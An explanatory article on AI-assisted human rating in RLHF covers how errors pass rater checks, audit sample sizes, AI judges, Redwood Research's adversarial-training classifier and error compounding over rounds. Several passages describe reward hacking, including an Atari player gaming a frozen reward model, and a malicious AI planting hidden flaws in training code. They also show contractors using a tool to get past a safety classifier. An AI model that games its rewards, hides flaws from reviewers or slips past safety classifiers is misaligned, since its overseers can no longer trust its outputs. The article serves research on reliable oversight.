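# AI assistance for the human raters who correct language models, and how errors can build up

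## Background: how people correct language models with AI help

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Training on large amounts of writing makes the model fluent, but not a dependable source of answers. The most likely continuation of a web page is often not what a user wants, and a model with no further training tends to invent facts, ignore instructions and occasionally produce abusive text. Developers therefore add a stage in which paid raters judge the model's answers, and then train the model towards what the raters approved. Raters choose, label, score, edit or write answers, and their job titles include annotator, contractor and teacher.

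Raters often have an assistant, an AI tool that suggests a verdict, drafts a better answer, points out faults or looks up evidence, while the rater makes the final decision. The assistant has a different role from the model being trained, though it may be a copy of the same network. How much the rater's final decision matters depends on how the rater and assistant divide the work. This question arises again each time a developer trains a new assistant on labels that raters approved with the old one's help.

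### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a user types in). The company then trained GPT-3, an existing model, to imitate those answers. Next, the model produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

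OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the chance that a rater prefers it is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−d). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for a lead of 1, and about 88% for a lead of 2. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer scores well because raters tend to pick answers like it.

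In the last step, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this step, with no human labels on any of them. The reward model applies what it learned from the raters' judgements to every answer it scores, so a consistent error in their labels can spread to answers that no person reads.

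The method worked well enough that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But it trains models on preferences that vary between raters. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their raters typically agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and that reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose data they were not trained on.

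People now use the term more loosely, for several overlapping methods, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some neighbouring techniques learn from the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, which uses a fixed stock of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting them as the model changes. Fresh judgements from raters let developers close loopholes in the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari video games, in which researchers froze the reward model and trained a new player against it. The player's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. A round is one pass from new labels to the next model and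 the next assistant.

### What a rater's final correction can be

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to the journalist Craig Smith for the podcast *Eye on AI*. According to an automatic transcript, published as *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, he described the human teachers as the people "providing the final correction to the system", a phrase that covers several different acts.

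Raters may choose between answers, as in the rankings above, or score one answer alone. When OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, for example, raters marked overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for particular faults, such as made-up facts. Raters may also edit a draft, and the edited text can then serve as an example to imitate or as the preferred answer in a comparison with the original. The lightest correction is approval, where the rater accepts a draft or a suggested label unchanged. A careful approval and a careless one leave the same record in the training data unless the developer also logs time spent or sources opened.

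### Forms of assistance

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and the model answers "1887". Construction began that year, but the tower opened in 1889. A rater has to mark the answer as accurate or inaccurate.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an assistant at Google DeepMind for roughly this job. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, selects quotations, writes out some reasoning and gives a rating. An experimenter can show a rater all of this or only some of it, depending on the kind of help being tested. One kind is a suggested label, such as "Inaccurate", perhaps with a confidence figure. Jain and colleagues ran their system 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the confidence. Another kind is retrieved evidence, such as a passage that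 gives the opening date, which the rater uses to reach a verdict.

Other assistants write critiques that list the faults in an answer, in this case that 1887 is the year construction started. OpenAI's CriticGPT is a later system of this type. An assistant could also draft a corrected sentence for the rater to edit or approve. For longer material, an assistant can provide summaries. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes earlier work in which raters used chapter summaries to judge the summary of a whole book without reading the book.

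Routing, by contrast, determines whether a person sees the item at all. Jain and colleagues call it hybridization. If the system's confidence exceeds a threshold, its verdict becomes the label and no person checks the item, so the system is acting as an AI rater. All other items go to a human.

These forms leave the rater with very different amounts to do, which matters most when the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant is checking a claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. It finds a page headed "Eiffel Tower, 1887–1889" and misreads the first date as the opening. A suggested label of "Accurate" would then mislead the rater. The quotation alone would do less damage, because the rater can see both years and question which one is the opening. An assistant that writes critiques would not object to the date, and the rater may well take that to mean the claim is correct. Under routing,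 if the assistant's confidence is high, the wrong label goes into the training data without a rater checking it.

### Saving time and judging better

In another interview that same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether AI could improve without humans, as game-playing systems have done. Sutskever said there was definitely hope of that, but he went on to describe a collaboration in which people do 1% of the teaching work and AI does 99%. He added, "You don't want it to be 100% AI", and said that the collaboration "teaches the next machine".

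He was describing something desirable, not reporting a measurement, and he did not say what the percentages count. Counting time and counting items would give very different safeguards. Suppose an unaided check takes five minutes. If the percentages count time, 1% leaves the rater three seconds per answer. If they count items, the rater spends the full five minutes on one answer in a hundred and does not check the other ninety-nine. Measured by data, the human share was already small. Sutskever told Patel that AI produced most of the data in reinforcement learning, since people only supplied the judgements behind the reward function.

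In HackerNoon's edited transcript of the *Eye on AI* interview, *An Interview With Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, Sutskever said that the teachers at the time used AI assistance and that the tools did most of the work. He said people still had to review the model's behaviour because the aim was eventually to reach "a very high level of reliability". He gave no figures for the labour or the reliability.

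Sutskever also raised reliability when Patel asked him to suppose that language models had produced little economic value by 2030 and to explain why. He thought this outcome unlikely, but said that if users still have to double-check everything, that "puts a damper" on what the systems are worth. He was talking about customers, but the same applies to raters, because an assistant saves them very little work if they must fully check every suggestion.

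These remarks mix two aims for AI assistance. The first is to get the same judgement with less labour, which is naturally measured in minutes per item. The second is to get a better judgement than the rater could reach alone, and measuring that requires a trusted answer to compare the labels with. OpenAI's 2022 case for assistance rests on the second aim. People struggle to find every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to produce work that looks good but contains mistakes they regularly miss.

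An assistant can save a rater time but make the labels less accurate, or do the reverse. A rater who accepts "Accurate" for the Eiffel Tower answer after three seconds saves time but may get the label wrong. Reading a critique, doubting it and opening two sources may lead the rater to the right label but take longer than working without help.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Most hopes for assisted rating rest on the idea that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. If so, a person can supervise a system that does things the person could not do. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that this holds for "many tasks", and supported the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

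Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, argued at greater length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging work is easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours for four people to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is correct, since both committees can miss the same flaw.

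Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails where there are few possible outcomes, as with yes-or-no questions. A suggested label answers such a question. To check whether "Accurate" is right, the rater has to find out when the tower opened, which is the whole task. They argue that the advantage returns when the answer comes with an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to assess than to write. In theory, that would favour critiques and reasoning over bare labels.

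Factual claims are also hard because they can take a long time to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. A model can write "1887" in a moment, but somebody then has to look it up. Wei adds that preparation, such as an answer key or a good set of tests for a program, can make checking fast. Retrieved evidence could count as preparation of this kind, provided it is sound.

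The most serious caveat seems to be Leike's own, that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. His example is a hidden flaw that malicious AI plants in training code by controlling the code's random numbers. He writes that if reviewers cannot safely run a piece of code, rewriting it themselves could be easier than finding its flaws. RLHF can produce a milder form of this problem without malice, because training for human approval favours errors that raters miss.

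### Assist the rater, replace the rater, or keep the rater apart

People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. Some want to give raters AI help because unaided human judgement is limited. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level, and they expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens. Their plan for Google DeepMind therefore uses both people and AI for oversight. Leike adds, in a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the assistant has an easier job, which makes it easier to supervise. OpenAI hoped that assistants could eventually do all the mental labour of evaluation and leave people to communicate their preferences.

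Replacing the human rater with a model goes a step further. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for instance, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. This appeals partly because of cost and partly because anyone can read a short list of principles, while nobody can take in tens of thousands of separate labels. A commenter named Charlie gave a more philosophical reason under a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who had argued that people must stay involved because they are the source of information about human values. Charlie replied that human judgements are inconsistent and shift with framing, so AI should learn a notion of values that is robust to the inconsistency. Charlie added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that can accurately predict the committee's verdict doesn't need to convene it. Bridgers and colleagues answered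 that somebody must first establish that the prediction is accurate, which takes some form of human input. Their reply shows why an AI rater cannot establish its own accuracy, but not that people must label every item.

The argument for keeping human judgement separate from AI judgement comes largely from research on search engines, where assessors decide whether a document answers a query. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) objected that nobody had shown that AI judgements reflect what real users need. They also warned that a model that both ranks the documents and judges the ranking will get an inflated score. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, extends the worry to assisted raters. A person who sees the machine's proposal before forming a view tends to go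 along with it, and errors compound when developers train an AI judge on the resulting labels.

Dietz grants that people working without AI help tire, overlook details and change their standards as they go. Dietz therefore proposes changing the order of work, so that the human first writes down what a good answer must contain and the AI then looks for it across many answers. In the running example, a rater would record that the answer must give 1889 as the opening year before seeing any verdict on "1887". Dietz describes a prototype but reports no test of whether its labels are more accurate.

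### The loop

In 2018, Leike and colleagues described the repeated form of assisted rating, which they called recursive reward modeling. Developers train a first agent on unaided human feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate the second, the second helps with the third, and so on, with increasingly hard tasks. At each step the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on earlier agents, which moves roughly toward Sutskever's 1%.

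If the assistant misreads the page about the Eiffel Tower, it may suggest "Accurate" for an answer that gives the start of construction as the opening date. If a hurried rater approves that label, it enters the training data and pushes the reward model towards such answers, and the next model becomes slightly more likely to produce them. If the developer also trains the next assistant on approved labels, that assistant becomes slightly more likely to label such answers "Accurate", and perhaps to report higher confidence when it does. The next rater then sees the same mistake in both the answer and the assistant's advice. A single label would hardly matter among tens of thousands, but a mistake that the assistant makes regularly and raters regularly approve might.

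A careful rater could also correct the error at any point in the chain, and the corrected label would then teach the next assistant the difference between the two dates. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggested that training might reduce the mistakes instead, for example by using groups of agents, or agents trained to look for and counteract them.

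## How reliable a single checked round can be

Whether mistakes grow or shrink over many rounds depends first on how many get past the rater in a single round. Three rates are enough to calculate that number.

### The errors left after a check

Suppose an assistant suggests a label for every item and a rater reviews every suggestion. The assistant's error rate, e, is the share of its suggestions that are wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of those errors that the rater corrects. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct suggestions that the rater changes to wrong labels.

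A final label can be wrong for two reasons. Either the assistant made an error and the rater missed it, which happens on a share e(1−d) of all items, or the assistant was right and the rater spoiled the label, which happens on a share (1−e)f. Adding the two gives the residual error:

residual error = e(1−d) + (1−e)f

For example, if e = 5%, d = 60% and f = 1%, the assistant gets 500 out of 10,000 labels wrong. The rater fixes 300 of these and misses 200. The rater also spoils 1% of the 9,500 correct labels, which adds 95 errors. That leaves 295 wrong labels, or 2.95%. The check reduces the number of errors by about two fifths, and the rater introduced almost a third of those that remain.

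Suppose the developer wants a residual error of 0.1%, or ten wrong labels in 10,000. Even a rater who never spoils a correct label could miss only ten of the assistant's 500 errors, which requires a catch rate of at least 98%. If the rater wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels, no catch rate is high enough, because those changes alone produce 95 wrong labels.

False corrections also matter more as the assistant improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct labels to spoil. With d = 60% and f = 1%, the rater makes the labels worse once the assistant's error rate falls below about 1.6%. The formula treats the rates as fixed averages, but in practice over-reliance can lower the catch rate where the assistant is most persuasive.

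### Why the targets are strict

A target of 0.1% matters because people increasingly use models for tasks with many steps, where small failure rates add up. If each of ten steps fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the task fails 9.6% of the time. With a failure rate of 2.95% per step, the task fails about 26% of the time, and with 0.1%, about 1% of the time. Tasks fail less often than this if failures cluster in the same tasks, or if the system can notice a failed step and repeat it.

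A trained model's error rate can differ from the error rate in its labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research in which a substantial amount of random label error caused only a moderate loss in neural networks' performance. Errors that all lean the same way are more harmful, because training does not average them out.

### What extra effort buys

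Raising the catch rate from 60% to 98% takes more work per item, probably a lot more. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to AI and then decides how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task and get it right with some probability. The catch rate is therefore the chance of detecting an error times the chance of fixing it. The model is optimistic because it has no false corrections.

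Huang and colleagues assume that checking has diminishing returns, because workers find the obvious errors first and then have to do slower work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. They model the chance of detecting an error at effort s as either 1 − e^(−αs) or 1 − 1/(1+αs), where α measures the worker's skill at checking. Suppose a worker who always fixes the errors they detect needs one minute to reach a 60% catch rate. Reaching 98% then takes a little over four minutes under the first formula and about 33 minutes under the second. Both formulas are modelling choices, so it is hard to predict how long very careful checking takes without measuring it.

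The worker also chooses how much effort to put in, and the reward for checking depends on how many errors there are to find. In the model, with the first curve and when each added unit of effort is equally burdensome, the share of items with an undetected error stays the same as the AI improves. For example, if the AI errs on 5% of items and the worker detects 60% of the errors, 2% of items have an undetected error. If a better AI errs on only 3%, the same worker puts in less effort and detects just a third of the errors, which again leaves 2%. Once the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the worker stops checking altogether. Huang and colleagues find more generally that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking. Their workers are fully rational and know how accurate the AI is, so these effects can occur without carelessness or misplaced trust.

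A worked example shows how real data could fit into the model. It uses the record of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The AI alone was correct on 36.8% of cases, the clinician alone on 44.7%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. Time per case fell by about a third. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors.

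That estimate is fragile. The percentages correspond to 14, 17 and 15 cases, so it depends on a net gain of one case over the AI alone. A clinician who corrected four of the AI's wrong readings and changed three right ones to wrong would have produced the same total. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

### Two readings of 1% of the work

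Sutskever's 1% could mean 1% of items or 1% of time, and the formula can be applied to either. If it means items, and a rater fully checks a random 1% of them, the error rate on those items falls from the assistant's 5% to 2.95%, while the other 99% stay at 5%. The overall error rate falls to about 4.98%. A perfect rater would bring it down only to 4.95%.

Choosing carefully which items the rater checks would help, but correcting 1% of the items can remove at most one percentage point of error. Even if every item the rater saw contained a mistake, 4% of labels would still be wrong.

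If the 1% refers to time, the rater has three seconds per item instead of five minutes. Assuming that a rater catches 60% of errors in five minutes, the first of Huang and colleagues' curves gives a catch rate of about 0.9% for three seconds. That would leave an error rate of about 4.95% before any false corrections. A real rater might catch more if many of the errors are obvious.

A random 1% check lets the developer estimate how many labels are wrong. If too many are, the developer may reject the batch, repair the assistant or have raters check everything. These responses take work beyond the original 1%.

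### How large an audit has to be

Measuring a very low error rate takes a large sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1−p)^n. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 checks. A developer who makes 3,000 random checks without finding an error can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after an error-free audit is 3 divided by the number of checks. At five minutes each, 3,000 checks take 250 hours. If the audit covers 1% of the data, reaching 3,000 checks requires 300,000 labels.

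Good labels can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, 3,000 checks will turn up at least one error about 78% of the time. After finding one error, the developer would need about 4,700 checks in total to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that auditors spot every error in the items they check. If they miss 40% of errors, a true rate of 0.1% looks like 0.06%, and it takes about 5,000 clean checks to support the claim. The developer must estimate this miss rate, for example by planting known errors among the items. Auditors may also object to labels that are correct. If they did this for 1% of correct labels, they would report about 30 errors in 3,000 correct labels, so someone has to settle each objection.

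### When the reference labels are wrong too

An audit compares the final labels with reference labels, which may also contain mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the reference labels on a yes-or-no task are wrong at random. Perfect final labels would disagree with them on 1% of items, and final labels with a 0.1% error rate would disagree on about 1.1%. To tell these two cases apart, the developer would need to know the reference labels' error rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. Shared errors are even harder to deal with, because when the same misunderstanding affects both sets of labels, they agree on the wrong answer and the audit counts it as correct.

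Researchers still run into this problem with current models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges on 54 directories of computer code, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so on those directories a judge that agrees with the reference is agreeing with another model. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. The human sample is also small. Even if a judge matched the experts on all 15 directories in a random sample, the result would support only the claim that its error rate is below about 18%.

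*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges remain sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and that they pass bad answers and reject good ones at rates too high to ignore. Most evaluation pipelines nevertheless treat the verdicts as the truth, or apply rough corrections such as asking the judge several times. The paper proposes to include the judge's two error rates in the calculation. For example, if a judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a pass rate of 87.5% means that 90% of the answers are good. The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the judge really passes 30% of bad answers, the same pass rate means that only 88.5% are good.

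Human raters can share errors too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one possible cause, which they call rater state shift. This is a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-regulation caused by working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material. Suppose a fifth of comparisons come from raters with this shift, and that it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a very comforting answer. The pooled preferences then shift by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. Raters who would have split 50–50 on a pair of answers now split 53–47, which gives the comforting answer a lead of about 0.12 in the reward model's score.

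Correlated raters also provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (n−1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, count as only about 48 independent raters. They assume this correlation because they know of no direct measurement for RLHF raters. With the same group size and correlation, 3,000 audit checks would count as roughly 144, and finding no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 2%.

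Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. If these come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same shift, so the test will not reveal it. The proposed audit therefore looks for traces of the shift in the finished model's answers. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, with at least five answers to each. Software measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to advice. If strained raters had shaped the model, the extra validation should appear mainly on the distressing prompts, while general training for warmth should raise it on all prompts.

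Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set thresholds in advance, including an effect size above 0.3 for the difference between models. They plan a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, but report no results. A positive result would show only that the measurements detect a pattern, because tracing it to raters would require their labelling records or a controlled experiment. Most of the evidence that this kind of work strains people comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so the effect on preference labels is still a hypothesis.

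### How far AI judges can replace human labels

Trustworthy human labels are expensive, so developers would like AI judges to supply most of the labels in an audit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save.

A developer who wants to know how often a model's answers are correct can have experts label a small random sample and an AI judge label both that sample and a much larger one. The developer measures how far the judge's average differs from the experts' on the small sample, then uses that difference to correct the judge's average on the large one. For example, if the judge passes 90% of the large sample, but its pass rate on the small sample is 4 percentage points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 86%.

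This estimate is right on average, but the correction is uncertain because it depends on a small sample. How much the judge helps depends on ρ, here the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of expert labels needed falls by a factor of at most 1/(1−ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. No other unbiased method using the same random samples can do better.

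A judge can agree with experts very often and still be of little use. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong. In a less extreme case, a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge passes 50 of the wrong answers and rejects 50 of the right ones. The judge agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, but the squared correlation between its verdicts and theirs (ρ²) is only about 0.2. Combining the judge's verdicts with 1,000 expert labels then gives about the same precision as 1,250 expert labels alone.

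Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on two tests: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor still stayed below two when the judge and the model it judged were similarly strong. These judges are now old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the model being judged.

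The limit loosens when the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. Savings above a factor of two are also possible where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The old assumption that checking is easier than doing therefore matters for audits as well as for training.

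The proof covers any cheap substitute for expert judgement, including crowdworkers, so it applies to an audit of labels that a rater has already checked. If those labels are 99.9% correct, a second judge, whether a person or a model, must be right more than 99.9% of the time to cut the expert work by more than half. The theorem is about the precision of an estimate, so it does not directly imply that 1,500 error-free checks could replace the 3,000 above.

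### Redwood Research's attempt at very high reliability

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to push the failure rate on a simple task far below the usual level. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more, which must not introduce a new injury to any character. An injury stood in for a catastrophic action by a future system. A second model, a classifier, scored each proposed sentence, and the system kept generating new ones until one scored as safe enough.

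The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts. They then hired contractors to find failures, which were passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The tool did much of the searching, while the contractor had to make sure that the passage still described an injury. Other people confirmed the label. The researchers added the failures to the training data, a method called adversarial training, and had contractors attack the new classifier.

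| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time contractors needed to break the classifier by more than a third, and adversarial training roughly doubled it. But a contractor could still break the final classifier in under half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues could also produce more blatant failures than the contractors had by using the tool themselves with different tactics.

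The classifier was very reliable on ordinary text even before this extra training. The test set had 100,033 excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four versions of the classifier missed only two or three of them. Without the filter, about 2.4% of the system's sentences contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the filter reduced this to about 0.003% before adversarial training and about 0.002% after it, a difference well within the margin of error.

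These results correspond to a catch rate above 99.9%, which the classifier achieved by rejecting about a quarter of the harmless sentences. In the residual error formula, a false correction rate of 25% would produce a very high residual error. Here a false alarm only meant drawing another sentence, and human judges found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. A labelling pipeline could also discard doubtful items, though it might lose many of the hard cases that the model most needs to learn from.

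The failure rate was so low that errors in the labels made it hard to measure. Two people labelled every excerpt in the test set, and they disagreed on 391 (0.39%), more than a hundred times the estimated failure rate. A more trusted person settled the disagreements, but injuries that both labellers missed went uncounted. Even with 100,000 excerpts, the best and worst classifiers differed by only one miss.

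Later that year, the podcaster Daniel Filan interviewed Ziegler in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hope of "many nines of reliability", as in 99.999%. Adversarial training had not measurably improved performance on ordinary text, and he thought other kinds of attack would probably still work.

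Ziegler partly blamed a definition of injury that was too broad. In one of the contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier, a character who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife. This counted as an injury because it implies that he had died too. Ziegler told Filan it would have been better to define the catastrophe narrowly and train the classifier to avoid a wider set of cases, leaving a margin of safety around the failures that mattered.

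## How errors could carry over from one round to the next

When a developer trains the next assistant on checked labels, the training data include the errors that the check missed. Extending the one-round formula to many rounds gives a rough idea of what happens to those errors. The rates here are invented for illustration.

### Adding up the rounds

Suppose one round ends with a residual error of x. In the simplest case, the next assistant learns every one of those errors and makes new ones on a further share n of items, so it is wrong on about x + n of them. The rater misses a share 1−d of these errors and spoils a share f of the correct labels. This gives:

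next residual error = (1−d)(x + n) + f

The formula works only for small error rates because it applies f to all labels, although a rater can introduce new errors only in the correct ones.

The residual error settles at the level where each round removes as much error as it adds. Setting the next residual error equal to x and solving gives:

settled residual error = ((1−d)n + f) / d

With n = 4% and f = 0.5%, the residual error settles at 3.5% if raters catch 60% of errors, and at 18.5% if they catch 20%. The approximation is poor at the higher level, where a more exact sum gives about 15.5%. Starting from error-free labels, the simple formula gives these figures:

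| Residual error after | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 2 rounds | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 3 rounds | 3.3% | 9.0% |
| 5 rounds | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| 10 rounds | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| Many rounds | 3.5% | 18.5% |

Errors therefore need not grow without limit, even if every assistant learns all the mistakes the last check missed. When the catch rate is low, errors settle at a higher level and take more rounds to reach it. After one round the two columns differ by only 1.6 percentage points, so a developer who measures early could badly underestimate the eventual difference.

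These results depend heavily on the assumption that each leftover error produces exactly one error in the next assistant. Training might instead drop some mistakes and spread others to similar questions. If each leftover error produces r errors on average, and d is the catch rate, the number of errors settles only when (1−d)r is below 1. Errors therefore start to multiply once r passes 2.5 at a catch rate of 60%, or 1.25 at a catch rate of 20%.

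### Errors that raters can see and errors they cannot

Some errors are also much harder to catch than others, which a single catch rate does not show. If the assistant takes a wrong date from a source that every rater trusts, the catch rate for that error is zero, however often they check. Suppose each round adds errors of this kind on 0.5% of items. After ten rounds they affect 5% of items and are still rising, while the errors that raters can see have levelled off at 3.5%. Auditors who trust the same sources would find only the 3.5%.

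Inherited errors are mostly hard to see, because they have already passed a check. For example, if an assistant makes easy errors on 2% of items and hard errors on another 2%, and raters catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, they catch 50% of the errors overall. After this check, easy errors remain on 0.2% of items and hard errors on 1.8%. If the next assistant repeats these remaining errors, the same raters will catch only 18% of them.

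If we ignore false corrections, error would eventually settle at 4% with a uniform catch rate of 50%. With the split between easy and hard errors, the easy ones settle at 0.2% and the hard ones at 18%. Planting known errors among the items, as in the audits described earlier, may not reveal this problem, because whoever plants an error must be able to recognise it.

The catch rate may also fall as raters trust the assistant more. Raters judge the assistant by the errors they notice, so their trust can grow while the errors they miss accumulate. Even the fully rational workers in Huang and colleagues' model check less as the AI improves. In the illustration, if the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, the assistant would have to cut its new errors from 4% to 0.25% to keep the residual error at 3.5%.

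Automatic checkers can get worse in a similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. With the illustration's other rates unchanged, that drop would raise the settled error from under 3% to around 20%. The study involved no human raters, so it is only an analogy for growing trust.

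There is some theoretical reason to expect a limit even to unseen errors, provided that the checker's beliefs stay fixed. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple statistical model that is retrained over many rounds. In each round, the model generates data, a checker (a person or another model) discards examples that are too far from what it believes, and the model is retrained on the rest. Filtering removes random scatter, which helps at first, but it also pulls the model towards the checker's belief. After many rounds the model converges to that belief, and the checker's strictness affects only how fast this happens.

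For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the checker believes it is 9.8. A model that starts at 9 improves until it reaches 9.8, while one that starts at 10.1 gets worse as it moves to 9.8. In assisted rating, though, part of the checker is an assistant that the developer retrains every round. If the assistant's mistakes influence what raters believe, the value they correct the model toward can change from one round to the next.

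### Random and consistent mistakes

Consistent errors do more harm than random ones. If raters mislabel a random tenth of answers about opening dates, a model still learns the right pattern from the rest. But if the mislabeled tenth are all answers that give the start of construction as the opening date, a model can learn that pattern, and doing so even improves its score on the training labels.

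In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this difference by training a stronger student model on a weaker supervisor's labels. They compared sets of labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of error. When the student could not predict the errors, it could filter them out with enough data and do much better than its supervisor, but it did only a little better when the errors were very easy to imitate. They caution that random errors are very different from the human errors that matter for supervising advanced AI.

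Assistance may turn random errors into consistent ones. If ten raters all approve the same wrong suggestion from an assistant, they make the same mistake instead of the different ones they could have made working alone. The remaining errors could therefore do more harm than the original ones, even if assistance halved the number of wrong labels.

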